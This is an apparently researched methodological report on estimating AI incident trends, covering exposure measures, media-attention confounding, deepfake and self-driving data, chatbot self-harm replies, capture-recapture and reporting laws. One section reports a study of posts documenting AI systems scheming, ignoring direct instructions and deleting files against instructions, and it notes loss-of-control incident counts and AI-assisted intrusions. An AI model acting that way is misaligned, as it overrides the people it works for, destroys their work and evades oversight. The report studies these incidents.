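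Self-driving cars have an unusually good measure of exposure, because California requires companies to report the miles their test vehicles drive. From December 2020 to November 2024 they reported 23.4 million miles, and the AIID recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The team found a slight downward trend in this rate and took it as a sign that incidents continued because of more driving rather than more dangerous driving. But with fewer than one incident a month, a trend of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.274). The miles also cover only California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

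Nobody records how many deepfakes people make. As a substitute, the team used stars on GitHub, the main website for sharing software code, where users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. They added up the stars of eight deepfake projects and gave older stars less weight:

Eₜ = sum over earlier months s of (new stars in month s) × 0.5^((t − s)/24)

A star from two years ago counts half as much as a new one, and a star from four years ago a quarter as much, on the assumption that old tools fall out of use.

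GitHub stars are a poor measure of use. Many people star a project without running it, and a scammer can make thousands of videos without starring anything. Other people make fakes with commercial apps that are not on GitHub. The projects the paper names, such as FaceSwap and DeepFaceLab, put one person's face on another's body, so their stars are of little use for estimating voice cloning. Publicity also attracts stars, which makes it harder to separate exposure from media attention in the next step. According to the paper, the results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per use.

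The team rescaled the star index to run from 10 to 100 "for interpretability", and this choice may matter as much. Multiplying the index by a constant would not change its growth rate. But if the lowest month became 10 and the highest 100, measured exposure grew tenfold between them, however much the stars grew. Suppose the weighted stars grew from 1,000 to 100,000 while incidents grew 20-fold. Incidents per star would fall to a fifth of their earlier level, but incidents per unit of the rescaled index would double.

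Mengesha and colleagues were stricter about deepfake scams and left the trend unclassified, because they found no usable figure for the number of attempts. They also left the trend in wrongful arrests after a facial-recognition error unclassified. There they measured exposure by the share of US jurisdictions whose police have the technology. The last survey, from 2020, found it in 54 of 268 cities. Extrapolating from that survey gave 32% of jurisdictions in 2025, with a plausible range of 25% to 56%, so the exposure alone was uncertain by more than a factor of two.

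### Media attention

For deepfakes, the full regression also includes search interest and a curved trend over time:

log(μₜ) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + c·Mₜ + log(Eₜ)

Mₜ is the number of worldwide Google searches for "deepfake" in month t, measured in standard deviations from the average. The coefficient c shows how recorded incidents vary with search interest when exposure and the trend are held constant. The team estimated c at 0.633, so a month with search interest one standard deviation higher should have 88% more recorded incidents (e^0.633 ≈ 1.88). The estimate is very uncertain (p = 0.121), with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 4.2 times as many incidents.

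Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret. When journalists write about deepfakes, contributors look for more cases, and the count rises without any more harm. But a wave of deepfake scams also makes more people search for the word. Suppose the number of scams doubles and the news about them raises search interest by one standard deviation. In the regression, that much extra attention alone predicts 1.88 times as many incidents, so the adjustment would shrink a real doubling to a 6% rise (2 ÷ 1.88 ≈ 1.06).

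Now suppose that a popular film about deepfakes raises search interest by the same amount, and contributors find 1.88 times as many cases because they are looking harder. This time the adjustment is correct. The two situations produce almost the same counts and searches, so the regression cannot distinguish them. The tornado model doesn't have this problem with population density, because tornadoes don't draw people to the places they hit.

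The AIID can create some of the attention itself. In 2026 a post on its blog said that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recounts that four days later The Guardian ran an article on deepfake fraud with a headline that called the post a study. Some readers of the article will have searched for the term, and some may have submitted cases to the AIID.

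The team did not adjust the self-driving car counts for media attention because they judged that bursts of coverage after a crash were too short to matter. One of their own results casts doubt on this. AIID counts were somewhat higher after Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, even though the company's crashes in California's official reports fell to almost none. The increase was not statistically significant, but extra coverage would push counts in the same direction.

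Analysts could reduce the circularity by using only attention unrelated to harm, such as interest in a film or a product launch. A more direct way would be to record how many hours contributors spend searching and how many articles they read. Until someone does that, analysts could publish the trend both with and without the adjustment. In the scam example, this would give a rise of between 6% and 100%. Publishing only the adjusted figure would hide how much the estimate depends on the cause of the attention.

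### Did deepfakes change in March 2022?

The AIID data for deepfakes cover 296 incidents and 1,114 reports from March 2017 to September 2025. For each month, the team compared the count with the regression's prediction:

excessₜ = log(yₜ) − log(μ̂ₜ)

yₜ is the number of incidents after the correction for late reports, and μ̂ₜ is the prediction. They then looked for abrupt changes with an algorithm called PELT, which divides a series into segments with different averages. A penalty for each extra segment keeps it from treating every fluctuation as a change.

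The main break came in March 2022, about a year before the surge in the raw counts. Over the next 43 months, the excess averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the long-run mean. The paper calls this shift irreversible and links it to "the mainstream release of high-fidelity generative tools", naming two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion.

Roop appeared on GitHub in May 2023 and FaceFusion in August 2023, 14 and 17 months after the March 2022 break. Neither program can have caused the break, though both could have added to the later growth.

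The date of the break is also unstable. It moved to February 2022 when the team gave stars a half-life of 6 or 12 months, and a rerun with the original 24 months put it in September 2021. With a lower penalty, PELT found five segments instead of three, and the large jump came in January 2023, when the average rose from 0.7 incidents a month to 6.7. The team also chose a setting for the random variation in the counts that fitted the data less well than another, because the better one left too little variation for PELT to work with. Every version still has a quiet early period and a more active later one, as the team reports, but a tenfold jump in the raw counts would show that without any adjustment.

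The meaning of the excess is also unclear. The paper interprets a positive value as more incidents than media attention and the available tools would predict, but the prediction also includes a curved time trend, which absorbs part of any steady rise in harm. The excess shows only departures from that curve. Before March 2022, the database had about one deepfake incident every four months, so most months had none. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, any such calculation has to replace the zeros with some small number, and the choice of number affects how low the early counts appear.

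A change at the AIID could explain the break about as well as new tools could. Its editors more than doubled the number of incidents in the database that year. Many of the additions were presumably older cases, but a larger effort would also have caught more new ones. If a change at the AIID were the whole explanation, other kinds of incident should have jumped at the same time. In the AIID's self-driving incidents from 2019 to 2025, PELT found breaks in February 2021, October 2022 and November 2024, but none in March 2022. This is weak evidence against a general change because there are so few self-driving incidents.

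The shift in the AIID's mix towards generated video, voice and images since 2022 is better evidence. A general increase in searching would have raised all categories and left their shares unchanged, so it cannot explain the whole surge. One or two busy contributors with a particular interest in deepfakes could still explain much of it. Researchers could test this by leaving out the most active submitters and checking whether the surge remains.

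The increase in recorded deepfakes around the start of 2023 is too large to be chance. The evidence for a separate change in March 2022 is weak. It is also unclear what has happened to the rate since then. From February to September 2025 the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in the series, yet the excess was back near its long-run average because stars had grown so fast. The paper leaves open whether deepfakes had become less harmful relative to their use or whether the star count had simply grown faster than the incidents.

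### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues begin with a precisely worded question, so that the harm and the exposure refer to the same thing. Their format, SORT, combines a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe into a question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" In their main example, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, the opportunity is a user seeking support about suicide or self-harm, the risk event is a reply that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, and the timeframe is a calendar year. Every harmful reply is then part of a conversation that also counts towards the exposure. By contrast, when GitHub stars are used to measure exposure to deepfake scams, a scam may have no connection with any of the stars.

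Relevant conversations tripled from 2024 to 2025 by their estimate, so whether chatbots became safer per conversation depends on which count of harm goes on top:

| Measure of harm | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Change per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold | doubled |
| Individual cases among those entries | 2 | 6 | 3-fold | none |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold | fell to 0.55 |

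Of the other six AIID entries for 2025, three were safety tests and three were articles about harm to many users. Mengesha and colleagues use the AIID only as a lower limit on harm, and a limit in the thousands has little effect on an estimate in the millions. Their conclusion that harm per conversation fell comes from the bottom row.

That row depends almost entirely on one source. Because the team calculated the harmful conversations by multiplying all relevant conversations by the proportion of bad replies, dividing harm by exposure gives

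harm per conversation = sum of (conversations in month m × qₘ) ÷ sum of (conversations in month m)

where qₘ is the proportion of bad replies in month m. If the true share of users in crisis were 0.3% instead of the 0.15% that the team assumed, both sums would double and the ratio would stay the same. An error in the US share of users cancels in the same way. What remains is the average of qₘ, weighted by how much people used chatbots in each month.

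The values of qₘ are the 60%, 20% and 8% that the team took from OpenAI's tests of its own models. For 2024 the average is simply 60%. For 2025, the user numbers imply that about 44% of the year's conversations took place by the end of July, 20% in August and September, and 36% after that. The average is

0.44 × 60% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.36 × 8% ≈ 33%

and 33 ÷ 60 gives the fall to 0.55. Had the replies not improved, harm per conversation would have stayed exactly the same, however many people used chatbots.

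The published figures leave room for error. OpenAI gave some percentages only in graphs or relative to other models, and gave none for the models it used before GPT-4o, so the 60% rate of bad replies for early 2024 is an assumption. Some users also choose older models. Most importantly, Mengesha and colleagues apply OpenAI's improvement to every other company's chatbot, although OpenAI's share of users had fallen to about 60% by late 2025. If the other companies' chatbots had stayed at 60% bad replies, harm per conversation would have fallen only to about 0.73 of its 2024 level, a drop roughly 60% as large as the one under their assumption.

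To allow for such errors, the team treated each of the four yearly totals as lognormal, with the estimate as the median. They set the 95% limits using their rough error factors, which were 2 for harm and 1.5 for conversations. They then drew all four totals at random many times and counted any change of less than about 5% as flat. "Mitigating", their term for growing exposure with falling harm per exposure, received a weight of 58.6%. "Unclassifiable" received 31.6%, and "escalating", in which harm per exposure rises, received 9.8%.

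Under the same assumptions, the probability that harm per conversation fell is about 82%, and the probability that it rose is about 14%. The 58.6% is lower than 82% because Mengesha and colleagues deliberately reduce the weights when the direction is in doubt. They subtract the smaller probability from the larger, which leaves about 68%, then divide this between the two classes in proportion to their probabilities and treat the rest as unclassifiable.

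They also drew the four totals independently. But they had calculated the number of harmful conversations from the total number of conversations, so many of the errors cancel. If only the average proportion of bad replies were uncertain, by a factor of 1.5 in each year, the probability of a fall would be about 97%. The greater danger is an error that random draws do not represent, such as a test on which newer models do better than they would in real conversations lasting weeks.

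### Incidents per use across the industry

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the paper on insurance for AI agents, attempts a broader measure, an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. It measures incidents by averaging four series: AIID incidents that involve generative or other advanced AI, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and US-centred data on lawsuits. To measure usage, it combines the numbers of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the total amount of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. Spending counts twice to balance the consumer measures. Each series is set to 1 in 2023 if it has data for that year.

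By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. To check whether one unusual series was responsible, the team recalculated the ratio without each series in turn and then without each pair. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception left out both the AIID and the lawsuits and relied on company disclosures that were mostly missing for 2023.

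This check shows that no single series is responsible for the decline, but it doesn't show that the series measure the right things. The size of the decline also varies widely with the choice of measures. AIID incidents per dollar of company spending fell by 91% in two years, because spending grew 25-fold while incidents roughly doubled. OpenAI's moderation figures per ChatGPT message, the only pair in which both numbers come from the same company, fell by 12.5% in one year. Spending, users and messages are different kinds of exposure, and nobody knows which of them harm should grow with.

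The incident counts have similar problems, and the paper calls their validity weak because they mix harm that occurred, misuse that companies stopped and allegations in court. Some of the lawsuits are copyright disputes over training data, which do not become more likely each time somebody uses a chatbot. Better detection by companies makes the decline look smaller than it is. If underreporting in the AIID is growing, as the paper suggests, that makes the decline look larger.

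For that second bias to produce the whole 80% fall with no change in harm per use, the overall reporting rate would have to drop to a fifth of its 2023 level in two years. For the AIID alone, measured against company spending, it would have to drop to less than a tenth. A drop that large seems unlikely while newspapers are still covering AI so heavily, although a smaller one could account for part of the decline. The paper concludes only that use is growing faster than recorded incidents, based on three yearly data points. It makes no claim about the absolute level of risk or how the losses are distributed.

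### Scheming incidents on social media

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, uses posts on X, formerly Twitter, instead of news reports. The team looked for cases in which users had posted evidence of an AI system scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers or users do not want. They also counted related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction, even when the system did not try to hide it. They expected news-based databases to miss most of these cases, because incidents such as a coding agent deleting files against instructions are rarely deadly or newsworthy.

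They searched X for posts that combined words for AI systems with words for scheming, and kept only those with a screenshot or a link to a shared conversation. After a first screening, they scored each case on a nine-point scale and accepted those that scored at least five. They then merged posts about the same event so that a popular screenshot would count only once. This left 698 incidents from more than 183,000 transcripts shared between October 2025 and March 2026.

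The last month had 4.9 times as many incidents as the first, while posts discussing scheming grew 1.7-fold. If attention alone had driven the count, the two should have grown at a similar pace. Instead, the number of incidents per post nearly tripled (4.9 / 1.7 = 2.9).

This comparison has the same circularity as the one using searches for "deepfake", but here it makes the estimate more conservative. Some people discuss scheming because they have just seen a new incident, so the incidents probably caused part of the 1.7-fold growth in discussion. Dividing by all of that growth overcorrects, and the true growth in incidents beyond the growth in attention may be larger than 2.9-fold.

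Growing use is a more serious problem because the comparison doesn't measure how much people used AI agents. If people on X used agents 2.9 times as much in March as in October, that would account for all the remaining growth, and each hour of use would be no more likely to produce an incident than before. People could also have become more inclined to post evidence, independently of any change in general discussion. Someone who has seen other users' screenshots of a misbehaving agent knows what to look for and that others will be interested. The amount of discussion about scheming may not capture this change, because it includes many people who never use an agent. Screenshots are also easier to fake than shared links, and a popular topic gives people a reason to fake them.

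According to Eastern Eye, the Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the UK government, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. The observatory defines an incident in the same way as the study, which found an average of 116 a month. To compare the two figures, researchers would need to know that the search terms and scoring had stayed the same, and how much discussion and use had grown by July. OpenAI's agents were also involved in the hack of Hugging Face that month, which gave users a reason to watch their own agents more closely.

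A second database, AIM, recorded the news about the July figure as a single entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). More than 300 incidents in one collection therefore count as one in the other, and an analyst who adjusted both counts for use, delay and attention would still get different trends.

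## What do legally required reports and overlapping databases show about missing incidents?

Legally required reports show that the AIID misses most collisions involving self-driving cars in California, and that its monthly count doesn't reliably show when those collisions rise or fall. The overlap between databases can in principle be used to estimate how many incidents are missing from all of them, but for the main AI databases this estimate would probably be far too low, because they draw on much the same news.

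### The AIID against California's collision reports

California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, whether or not the press covers it, with penalties for companies that don't comply. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* therefore treats the DMV record as the closest available approximation of a true count, and compares it month by month with the self-driving incidents in the AIID from January 2019 on.

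The DMV received 793 collision reports, about ten a month on average and up to 22 in a single month. The AIID recorded 39 incidents in the four years to November 2024, which is fewer than one a month, and never more than 4 in a month. Even if all 39 had been California collisions, the AIID would have recorded less than a tenth of the collisions that companies reported.

A low reporting rate would not distort the trend if it stayed constant, but the two series hardly move together. Their correlation is 0.123, where 1 would mean they rise and fall in perfect step. Delays in news coverage explain little of the mismatch. Allowing the AIID to lag by two months raises the correlation to 0.199, the highest for any shift of up to six months, and even that could be due to chance.

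The paper also sorts each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and recent trend of the count. The two series are in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is 0.062, close to the 0 that would mean agreement no better than chance. Much of the disagreement comes from the 46 months in which the AIID had no incidents, a phase that never occurs in the DMV series. In the other 39 months, the phases matched about a third of the time, compared with roughly a fifth expected by chance.

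The paper's search for abrupt shifts in reported collisions had a similar result. It found five in the DMV series, in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. Only the February 2021 and November 2024 shifts also appear in the AIID series, so an analyst using only the AIID would have missed the other three.

Part of this mismatch comes from small numbers. Suppose the AIID picked up every DMV collision with the same fixed probability p, as if by lottery. The reporting rate would then be perfectly constant, yet the expected correlation would be only

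√(pV ÷ (pV + (1 − p)m))

where m is the average monthly number of DMV collisions and V is its variance. Take p = 8%, m = 10 and a standard deviation of 5, so that V = 25. (The standard deviation is a guess that fits a range of 0 to 22.) The formula gives √(2 ÷ 11.2), or about 0.42. Over 85 months, chance would usually put the measured value between 0.2 and 0.6. The actual 0.123 is lower than that, so small numbers probably don't explain everything, but nobody should have expected a correlation anywhere near 1.

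The same arithmetic applies to Cruise, which had six to eight collisions a month before it suspended its robotaxis in October 2023 and almost none afterward. At a reporting rate of 8%, losing seven collisions a month would lower the AIID's count by about half an incident a month, which is hard to see in a series that varies between 0 and 4.

The two series were also designed to count different things. The DMV counts collisions in California, however minor, while the AIID counts alleged harm and near harm anywhere. The paper's 75 self-driving incidents include allegations from May 2021 that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a December 2017 case about the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, which involved no self-driving car. A fairer test would look for each of the AIID's California collisions in the DMV record, and for each of the DMV's most serious collisions in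 the AIID.

It is also unclear how many months the comparison covers. The paper gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but reports results for 85. An appendix places October 2023 at position 57 in the series, which fits a January 2019 start if the first month is numbered zero. An 85-month series with that start would run to January 2026, eleven months after the AIID data end. If the calculation counted those extra months as having no AIID incidents, the two records would look less alike than they were.

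Even so, the AIID's monthly count is not a reliable measure of self-driving collisions. There is also little support for the slight fall in AIID incidents per mile, which was not statistically significant.

### Mandatory records have biases too

A legal duty changes which events people report, and the rules often set a different threshold from the one in the record an analyst wants to compare. Here are three crash rates that might seem comparable:

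| Record | What it counts | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Self-driving incidents, mostly from the news | 1.67 |
| California DMV | Every collision that testing companies must report | about 20 |
| US police reports | Crashes of human drivers that reached the police | about 2.1 |

The DMV rate is a rough estimate that assumes the 793 reports were spread evenly over the period. Self-driving cars look slightly safer than human drivers in the AIID data but about ten times as dangerous in the DMV data. The DMV rate is higher mainly because a company must report minor damage, such as a scraped bumper, that two human drivers would settle between themselves. The comparison between the AIID and police figures comes from *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, which warns that the AIID includes near misses and software anomalies that no human driver would report to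 the police.

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies nationwide to report crashes of vehicles with driving automation under its Standing General Order. NHTSA issued an amended order on 24 April 2025, which took effect on 16 June. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) objects that the new version drops some reports that companies previously had to file and does little about companies that underreport. A few months earlier, one of the president-elect's transition teams had recommended abolishing the order, according to a Reuters story that Consumer Reports cites.

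Dropping a category of reports lowers the count without making any car safer. There appears to be no published estimate of how large this effect is, and growth in driving could easily hide it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had covered 170.7 million miles by the end of December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. That is nearly 30 million miles in at most two months, more than all the test driving companies reported in California over the four years to November 2024.

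An analyst could correct for the break by removing older reports, which NHTSA keeps in an archive, that companies would not have to file under the narrower rule. This works only where the older reports contain enough detail to show whether the narrower rule would cover them. NHTSA also warns that several companies may report the same crash, sometimes with different details, so there are more reports than crashes. If a company started reporting its partner's crashes as well as its own, the number of reports would rise even if the number of crashes stayed the same.

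### Crashes that human drivers never report

To judge whether a self-driving car is safer than a person, researchers need to know how often people crash, and the police never hear of many minor crashes. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has one crash per million miles and reports all of them, while human drivers have two police-reported crashes per million miles. (These numbers are invented.) If the police hear of every human crash, the robotaxis crash 50% less often. If they hear of only half, the human rate is really four, and the robotaxis crash 75% less often. In general,

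reduction = 1 − (A × q) ÷ H

where A is the robotaxis' crash rate, H is the police-reported rate for human drivers, and q is the share of human crashes that reach the police.

Kusano and colleagues, researchers at Waymo, corrected for this in 2024, along with differences in vehicle type and road type. In 7.1 million driverless miles, they found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers would have had. They later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and split it into eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

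The correction has to differ by severity, because people are much more likely to call the police about an injury than about a dent. Comparing only police-reported crashes avoids the need for q, but only if robotaxi companies and ordinary drivers call the police equally often. A company that calls them after every scrape would look less safe than it is. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore gives a range of answers, based on different assumptions about which crashes the police would record for both self-driving cars and human drivers.

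That paper also compares the mix of crash types instead of crashes per mile. If the police hear of half of the crashes of each type, intersection crashes make up the same share of recorded crashes as of all crashes, so the reporting rate cancels out, as a constant rate does in a trend. It doesn't cancel out if the police hear of most intersection crashes but few of the cars that hit a post in a car park.

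Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Claims miss some crashes too, since some drivers pay for small repairs themselves, but their gaps differ from those in police records. The two kinds of record agree on the direction of the difference, so unreported human crashes are unlikely to explain the whole result.

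Comparisons between AI and people will need the same care in other fields. If a hospital logged every error by a diagnostic AI but learned of doctors' errors only when someone complained, the AI would seem more dangerous even if both made the same number of mistakes.

### Estimating what no list contains

Capture-recapture comes from the study of animal populations. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second sample. If a quarter of the second sample carries marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake. The same reasoning works for two lists of incidents:

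N ≈ n_A × n_B ÷ m

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of incidents on lists A and B, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose list A has 200 incidents, list B has 150, and 60 are on both. List A contains 60 of B's 150 incidents, or 40%. If A also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500. The two lists together contain 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different incidents, so 210 would be on neither.

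The estimate is uncertain because the overlap depends partly on chance. If the true total were 500, lists of this size would usually share between 50 and 70 incidents, which gives estimates from 600 down to 429. The uncertainty is much greater when the overlap is small. If only five incidents were on both lists, finding a sixth would cut the estimate from 6,000 to 5,000.

The bigger problem is that the formula assumes independence, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Lists built from the news break this assumption badly. In the following invented example, a hand-edited database and an automated one both rely on news coverage:

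| True incidents | Number | On the edited list | On the automated list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered widely | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Covered briefly | 200 | 40 | 60 | 12 |
| Never in the news | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 130 | 150 | 93 |

The formula gives 130 × 150 ÷ 93, or about 210 incidents. The lists contain 187 different incidents, so this estimate implies that only 23 are missing, when 813 are. Most of the error comes from the 700 incidents that could not have appeared on either list. The rest comes from widely covered incidents, which are likely to appear on both lists and so inflate the overlap. If all 300 incidents that made the news had been equally likely to be listed, the formula would have given about 300.

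The real databases also take incidents from each other, in addition to relying on the same newspapers. The AIAAIC was among the largest submitters to the AIID in 2024, so some cases passed directly from one to the other. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID, so pairing those two would produce a complete overlap, and the formula would give an estimate of zero missing incidents.

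Other errors make the total too high. AIM contains many duplicates and general stories, which add to n_B but can never match an AIID incident. The AIAAIC includes controversies outside the AIID's definition of an incident. Two databases may also describe the same event under different dates or headlines, and every match researchers miss raises the estimate. In the example with 500 incidents, recognising only 45 of the 60 matches would raise the estimate to 667. These errors could partly cancel those from shared news, but researchers could not tell how much from the total alone.

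No published study appears to have applied capture-recapture to the AIID, AIM and AIAAIC, and nobody seems to have measured how much they overlap. Without the overlap, the sizes of the lists are not enough to estimate the total number of incidents. Agarwal and Nene counted 905 incidents in the AIAAIC and 657 in the AIID on 5 May 2024. If the AIAAIC had contained all 657 of the AIID's incidents, the capture-recapture formula would give a total of 905. If it had contained half of them, the total would be about 1,800, and with a quarter it would be about 3,600.

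*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to a related problem, estimating how many actions by AI agents are missing from computer logs. All of its data are synthetic, so researchers can check the estimates against a known total. But real logs may depend on each other in ways that the simulations don't include.

### Which lists would help

Researchers cannot test whether two lists are independent using the lists alone, because the formula needs all three counts they provide (incidents on A only, on B only and on both) to estimate the total and each list's reporting rate. A third list raises the number of counts to seven, which lets researchers estimate how strongly the lists in each pair depend on each other, but they still have to assume that there is no further dependence among all three together. That assumption fails for the AIID, AIM and AIAAIC because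 an incident that never made the news is missing from all of them.

A list from a different kind of source would help much more than another news database. For example, researchers could match the AIID's California collisions to the DMV's reports. If, hypothetically, the AIID had 30 such collisions and 27 were in the DMV record, the DMV record would be about 90% complete, and its 793 reports would imply roughly 880 collisions. The lists would still not be fully independent, because journalists read the DMV reports and a company is unlikely to hide a crash that has been on television. Both effects would raise the estimate of completeness.

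*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. At least ten systems contribute reports besides the main one. Air traffic organisation staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources.

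These figures also show that a simple overlap calculation can be badly misleading. Out of every 100 database entries, air traffic staff reported about 14 and other sources reported 93, with 7 reported by both. The two-list formula gives 14 × 93 ÷ 7, or 186 collisions, so only 54% would be in the database, far below the 91% estimate. One likely reason is that air traffic staff notice collisions that pilots and airport workers miss, which makes the overlap smaller than it would be if the sources reported independently. The 91% estimate also covers only commercial aircraft, while the database may be broader.

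For AI, the less dependent sources might include insurance claims, complaints to regulators, helpline records and surveys of users. A bank's customers could report voice-cloning fraud in a survey even if no newspaper had covered it. Matching survey reports to incidents in the AIID would be difficult, because an anonymous respondent cannot be looked up there.

### The new AI reporting laws

Governments have begun to require incident reports for AI, but the duties are narrow and the reports will mostly stay private. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the position in May 2026 was as follows:

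| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Must the reports be published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office | No |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No |
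| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | As in California | No |

The EU's reports go to different authorities, and no rule requires anyone to combine them. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. They count the EU as the only jurisdiction with a reporting duty specific to AI, but Wei and Heim (2025) also include China, where a 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government. The disagreement is probably about whether illegal content counts as an incident.

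These laws cover some harms that news databases miss, but they leave out others. The unfair credit-scoring model would be a high-risk system in the EU, so the lender might have to report it, but only if someone noticed the unfairness. A deepfake scam is unlikely to appear in any of these records, because the scammer will not file a report and the company that made the software may never learn of the fraud.

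When a new law requires companies to report incidents, a larger share of incidents gets reported and the count rises, as it did with NCMEC's trafficking reports in 2025. This happens even if incidents are no more frequent. The first year's count may also include older incidents that companies discover while setting up their reporting systems.

After the first rush of reports, the count could rise or fall, because lawyers may advise companies either to report anything doubtful or to read the criteria as narrowly as possible. Wei and Heim point out that the threat of fines can discourage companies from reporting to a regulator, which is why some industries keep a separate, voluntary system for learning from mistakes. An AI company that reports fewer incidents in its third year may have become safer or may be reading the criteria more narrowly.

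The reports are confidential, so they will not add incidents directly to the AIID or AIM. They could add some indirectly, because a company that must investigate incidents will keep better records, and some of those records will come out in court or in the press. The databases' yearly totals could then rise for several years after the laws take effect, at different times in Europe and the United States.

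Regulators could make late reports easier to correct for by publishing monthly totals for each type of harm, with the dates of both the incident and the report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends reporting deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Strict deadlines would shorten delays, so anyone adjusting recent counts for late reports would need a new estimate of how long reports take to arrive once the deadlines took effect.

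### Japan's breach reports in October 2026

A duty that has been in force for years avoids the jump that comes with a new law. Japan requires companies to report breaches of personal data within three to five days of discovering them, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the autumn of 2026 the number of reports shot up. The table uses figures from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent breaches through unauthorised access by Japan's privacy regulator:

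| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports affecting over 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The total of 2,094 in six and a half months far exceeded the 1,256 that Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives for the whole of the previous fiscal year. The figures leave out breaches reported to other authorities, such as those at banks and telecoms companies.

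Better reporting alone probably doesn't explain the increase. A company can more easily overlook or conceal a breach of 500 customer records than one of five million, so the largest breaches are a rough anchor, as populous areas are for tornadoes. If companies had only become more diligent, reports of small breaches should have risen most. Instead, the daily number of reports rose about fivefold from September to October, and reports of breaches affecting more than a million people rose about eightfold. The size of 197 of the October breaches was still unknown, but learning their sizes could only raise the count of breaches affecting more than a million people.

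But the number of attacks may have risen much less than the number of reports. The commission notes that a company and the contractor that handles its data may both report the same event. An attack on one cloud provider can produce reports from many of its customers, including several large ones. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a 13 November attack on KARTE, a service of the company Plaid, that caused breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, this one attack would add more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October.

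Jiji Press also cites a private survey that found fewer than 10 breaches a month at cloud service providers until the summer and 52 in November. Those 52 were about a fifth of the survey's 237 breaches that month, so most started elsewhere. The two totals clearly measure different things, since the survey's figure for all of November is far below the commission's 830 for half of October.

Official warnings may have brought in some of the October reports, though they cannot explain the rise from July to September. *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026), an article in the Japanese security publication ScanNetSecurity, lists the warnings. A minister spoke to the public about the leaks on 6 October, ministries agreed on 8 October to alert the industries they oversee, and the government told businesses on 9 October to check their web systems. Companies that then searched their logs could have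 found breaches from weeks earlier. Daily figures would show whether the surge began before 6 October, and sorting the breaches by the date of the intrusion would show how many were old.

The evidence that AI contributed to the surge is weaker than the evidence that the surge happened. According to ScanNetSecurity, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office considers it highly likely that the attackers used AI to examine targets and break in. The office describes attackers who search Japanese websites exhaustively for a way in, then find the database and take personal data fairly quickly. AI agents are well suited to this, but attackers automated such searches long before they had AI. A newly discovered flaw in widely used software, or a single active criminal group, could produce a similar surge.

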